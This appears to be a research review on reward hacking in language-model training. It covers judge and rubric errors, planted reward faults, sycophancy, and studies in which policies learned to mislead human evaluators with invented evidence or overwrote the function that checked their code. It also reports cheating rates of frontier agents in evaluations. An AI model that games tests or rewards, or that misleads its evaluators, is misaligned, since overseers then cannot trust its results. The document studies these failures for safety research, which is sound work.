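The two sides also differ on whether temporary gaming does lasting harm. The defenders worry that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could strengthen some part of the policy that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or train the policy to conceal it better. The critics expect brief gaming to have little effect on the policy's behaviour elsewhere. The failed recoveries in Wolf and colleagues' experiments show that damage can persist, but that damage was a loss of quality and variety, not learned deception.

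The critics also suggested using direct preference optimisation to avoid the problem, since it has no separate reward model to exploit. The defenders suspected that the problem would remain in a less visible form. Later experiments by Rafailov and colleagues supported this suspicion, finding that policies trained this way still overoptimised.

More labels may not help at all with tasks that people can't judge. The defenders suggest that an AI assistant could learn to say "I don't know" about answers that people wouldn't understand, including adversarial ones, and leave them to a more elaborate form of oversight. That may be easier than answering correctly every time, but the assistant would still have to recognise adversarial answers, which is an unsolved problem.

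### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful measurement would be how many new labels a policy needs for each equal gain in true quality. Steady growth in that number would favour the critics, while growth by a multiple with each gain would favour the defenders.

When labels are collected in advance, the number needed grows very fast with the gain. Under the formula from Aouad and colleagues, 1,000 comparisons that are all relevant to a prompt allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. Doubling that limit would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

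Fresh labels could change this, because the formula assumes that people choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Suppose a policy achieved the first gain and people then compared 1,000 pairs of its new answers. If those answers varied in quality as much as the old ones, a second gain of the same size might be possible, for a total of 2,000 comparisons. Real policies will probably fall between these extremes. Aouad and colleagues don't analyse labels collected in response to earlier results, leaving that for future work.

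Asghari and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence. Their method updates the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. For each request, the policy generates 16 answers, and the method selects for comparison the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the 100 small scorers. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Asghari and colleagues project that one million labels used this way would match a billion used in ordinary training.

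That thousandfold saving is extrapolated far beyond the data. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro also replaced human choices in both training and the final evaluation, so any successful exploit of that model would have counted as an improvement. Even so, the tenfold saving was measured, and it supports the critics' view that better labelling methods can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

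*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) adds theoretical support. It presents a labelling method whose total shortfall from the best policy grows polynomially, not exponentially, with every quantity in its model. After T rounds, the total is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a setting that balances higher reward against staying near the starting policy. When β is 1, halving the average shortfall per round takes about eight times as many rounds. However, the model treats answers as a list of separate options, and language allows far too many answers to list.

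Evidence on whether corrections carry over to new exploits is less encouraging. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the 30,000 comparisons behind their counselling reward model. In each pair, the preferred reply avoided all the exploits they had found in earlier training, and the other showed at least one. A new policy trained against the corrected reward model soon gamed it too, mostly in different ways. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

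This was only one round of correction, and language models chose the pairs with help from the old reward model's scores, so it doesn't show that repeated human labelling would fail. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, each round shrank the problem, though by less each time. Researchers could test the question more directly by tracking the number and severity of new exploits in each round, over many more rounds.

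Speed matters as well as the number of labels. In Baldo and colleagues' ordinary counselling run, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% within 200 training steps, or 102,400 replies. In the story-writing run, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic". To find such habits during training, the researchers had a language model read 32 recent replies every five steps, or about 1,280 over a full run, which is few enough for a small team of people to read.

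The language model described each bad habit, and a second model checked every new reply for these habits and deducted half a point for each one it found. This mostly kept quality from falling, although the counselling score still dropped from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 by the end. The method can act only after a habit has appeared in several replies, and a policy could learn to exploit the checking model. Still, the result suggests that corrections can sometimes keep pace with gaming when people don't have to label every example.

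To compare ordinary and adversarially trained reward models fairly, researchers could train policies with each, give both the same supply of fresh human labels, and record how many labels each needs to reach the same true quality. Repeating the test with larger models, and on tasks that the starting model can't yet do, would show whether the difference in labels grows. Researchers could also compare ordinary relabelling with the stricter method that rolls the policy back after every failure, and measure how many extra labels and how much extra computation it takes to never reward an exploit.

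## When the standard itself is wrong

A judge can give a bad answer a high score because it misread the standard or because the standard itself is flawed. Suppose a medical rubric requires answers to list a drug's side effects. A judge that credits an answer for only hinting at them has misread the rubric. But if the rubric has no criterion about doses, a judge can apply it correctly and still give a high score to an answer that lists every side effect and recommends a dangerous dose.

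Let V be an answer's true quality, S the score it would get from someone who applied the standard perfectly, and P the score it actually gets. Then

P − V = (P − S) + (S − V)

The first bracket is the scorer's error in applying the standard, and the second is the error in the standard itself. An optimiser can exploit either, but adversarial training shrinks only the first, because it trains the scorer to match the standard more closely.

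### Rubrics as rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two errors separately. They trained language models to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = [sum of w · g over positive weights + sum of |w| · (1 − g) over negative weights] / sum of all |w|

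Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Undesirable features have negative weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the likeliest diagnosis, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and −2 for making a false claim. An answer that names the diagnosis, doesn't mention a doctor and makes no false claim earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. In the researchers' own data every weight was positive, so a rubric could require accuracy only through a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements".

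Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To check both judges, the researchers had a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers against the same rubrics. They did not use the panel's grades in training. On the original model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of each.

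### Credit that the panel rejected

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a judge newly credits three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. If the whole panel rejects the 3-point criterion, the exploitation rate is 30%, or 3 of the 10 points. If only two panel members reject the 2-point criterion, it doesn't count toward the rate, so the measure is conservative.

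| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the new credit. The main policy had only 7 billion parameters, but versions with 14 and 32 billion, still small by current standards, showed much the same rise in medicine.

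Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, read claims into answers that didn't state them, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. All three are misreadings, so a better judge can reduce them.

Some of the credit that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may have been deserved. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as individual panel members did, while the weak judge did worse.

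A developer without a panel can use a warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues call the self-internalisation gap. The developer shows the policy the rubric, has it write answers, and measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's score peaking, while the training judge's scores gave no such warning. But this method treats answers written to the rubric as the ideal, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

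### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

In the strong judge's medical run, the policy learned to satisfy a faulty rubric. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
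|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because about 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

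During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the "include this" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given how the criteria were weighted, the gain added about 13 percentage points to the average reward, and the loss subtracted less than 0.2. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers also contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of an answer's claims that were false had almost no correlation with how well it met the "include this" criteria. The panel's scale for factual correctness counts errors, so a long answer gets a lower rating than a short one with the same error rate. That seems reasonable for medical advice, where each false claim can do harm.

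The judges without a rubric still had a standard, because their instructions told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. This probably increased their preference for the original model. No humans compared the answers. The evidence about the cause is also only correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether giving accuracy more weight in the rubrics would prevent the decline. They trained each configuration only once.

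Better judging still helped. In the four main runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 with the weak judge and 0.3 with the strong one. Correcting the misreadings therefore removed more than half of the decline in both fields, but not all of it.

An outside benchmark revealed the judge's errors more readily than the rubric's. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316, an apparent success, but HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to what an answer includes. When the panel judged answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, it rated the trained model 0.24 points below the original.

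Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe rubric gaming as overfitting to one fixed rubric. Their framework allows averaging the reward over several rubrics for the same prompt. That could help if each rubric omits something different, but it would do little about a shared preference for inclusion.

### Planting a known fault

Researchers usually can't observe an answer's true quality, and a judge may have several faults at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a fault themselves. They gave each answer the reward

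clean judge's score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each feature on instruction-following tasks and again on health questions. The policy gamed the reward in six of the eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

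The second judge can cause this just by detecting self-praise correctly, so making it more robust wouldn't help. The policy receives only the total, so a bad criterion that a judge applies accurately can do as much damage as a bias in the judge.

The damage varied with the fault. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted fault raised its score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

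The policy found a fault sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to accompany good answers. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high for good answers as for poor ones, and the policy didn't start to exploit self-praise until after step 450. On health questions, blessing phrases were about equally common in good and poor answers, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that policies may find some of the least conspicuous faults first.

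Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for signs of gaming, without access to the clean scores. Its best version located the start of gaming to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined samples from one step at a time, each missed three of the six cases. Each run had only one planted fault, so natural mixtures of faults may be harder to detect.

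### Human approval as the standard

Human approval can also be a faulty standard. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and what reward it earns in training. If a policy learns what convinces people as well as what raises the training reward, spot checks may not reveal the problem.

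The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they tried one reward model trained on ratings of similar answers and another trained on general chatbot preferences. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and gave ten computing and engineering students ten minutes to judge each program.

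| Task | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

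A perfectly robust predictor of human approval would still reproduce people's mistakes. Suppose 70% of people approve of a correct answer and 75% approve of a wrong one with invented statistics. A reward model that predicts both figures exactly will score the wrong answer higher, so training will favour it. Modelling people's current preferences more accurately can't fix this, but giving them more time, or a way to check the statistics, could change which answer they prefer.

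### What later work found about misleading answers

Later work casts doubt on how far this experiment applies to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the policy was given only the beginning of each story during training, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the right answer. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

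Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they kept the new policy and the reasoning but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result.

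The critics accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not redo the human study. The programming task had related problems: its setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that many companies also shorten long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

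Their experiment is therefore best read as a test of what happens when a policy can't find the right answer and its scorer can't recognise it. This fits the earlier argument that gaming is most attractive when honest improvement is hardest. The experiment provides little evidence about tasks where the policy and scorer have the information they need, but it may be a fair model of work too difficult for people to check.

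AI judges can share the same weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained policies against judges that didn't have the correct answers, and measured accuracy with a hidden check. Training made the policies' errors more convincing without making their answers more correct. When three judges from different model families all had to approve an answer, they still passed 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Training directly against all three didn't help either.

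### Preferences for agreement

People may also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to feel that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to think their chosen system gave the most useful advice. A reward model that predicted these choices accurately would favour sycophancy.

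Real preference data are less one-sided. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, whatever the average over all answers. It proposes constraining training to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level, without changing the reward model.

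Sometimes people don't share a standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that experts judging how AI responses handled boundaries had an agreement score of 0.087, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Averaging their ratings gives a reward model a definite target, but that target may not match any expert's view.

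### Tests and rules

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding a program for passing automatic tests. A test applies its rule exactly, but a program can pass without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

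More thorough tests would close that loophole. Developers should worry most about tests that pass wrong answers, because *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that passing wrong answers generally does more damage in training than failing correct ones. The survey also warns that better results after training on automatic rewards don't prove that the rewards captured what developers wanted.

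Policies can also interfere with the tests themselves. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B was supposed to solve programming problems but could overwrite the function that checked its solutions. It learned to do so in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 steps, and did it 79% of the time in evaluation. Adding more tests to that function wouldn't have helped, because the policy could replace them all. The developers would have had to keep the policy from changing the function.

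In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI reports that it couldn't produce high rates of gaming in any training run it could feasibly study, unless it prompted models to look for exploits. It also found that a program can pass a weak test and fail a better one because of an unintentional bug. A developer who counts every such program as gaming will overestimate the problem.

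Cheating also affects the tests used to measure finished models. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that cheats may appear to have an ability when it has only found a way around the task.

Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of whether AI agents exploit weaknesses in how their work is checked. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

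These rates show how often finished agents cheat when they have the chance, not how they learned to, so they don't measure faults in reward models. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan believes that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward. That check could be a reward model, but it could equally be a set of tests. Developers also differ in how much they train their models not to cheat.

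The rates also depend on the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. That was the lowest rate of the models reported, but nearly three times Claude Opus 5.5's rate on Gray Swan's test.
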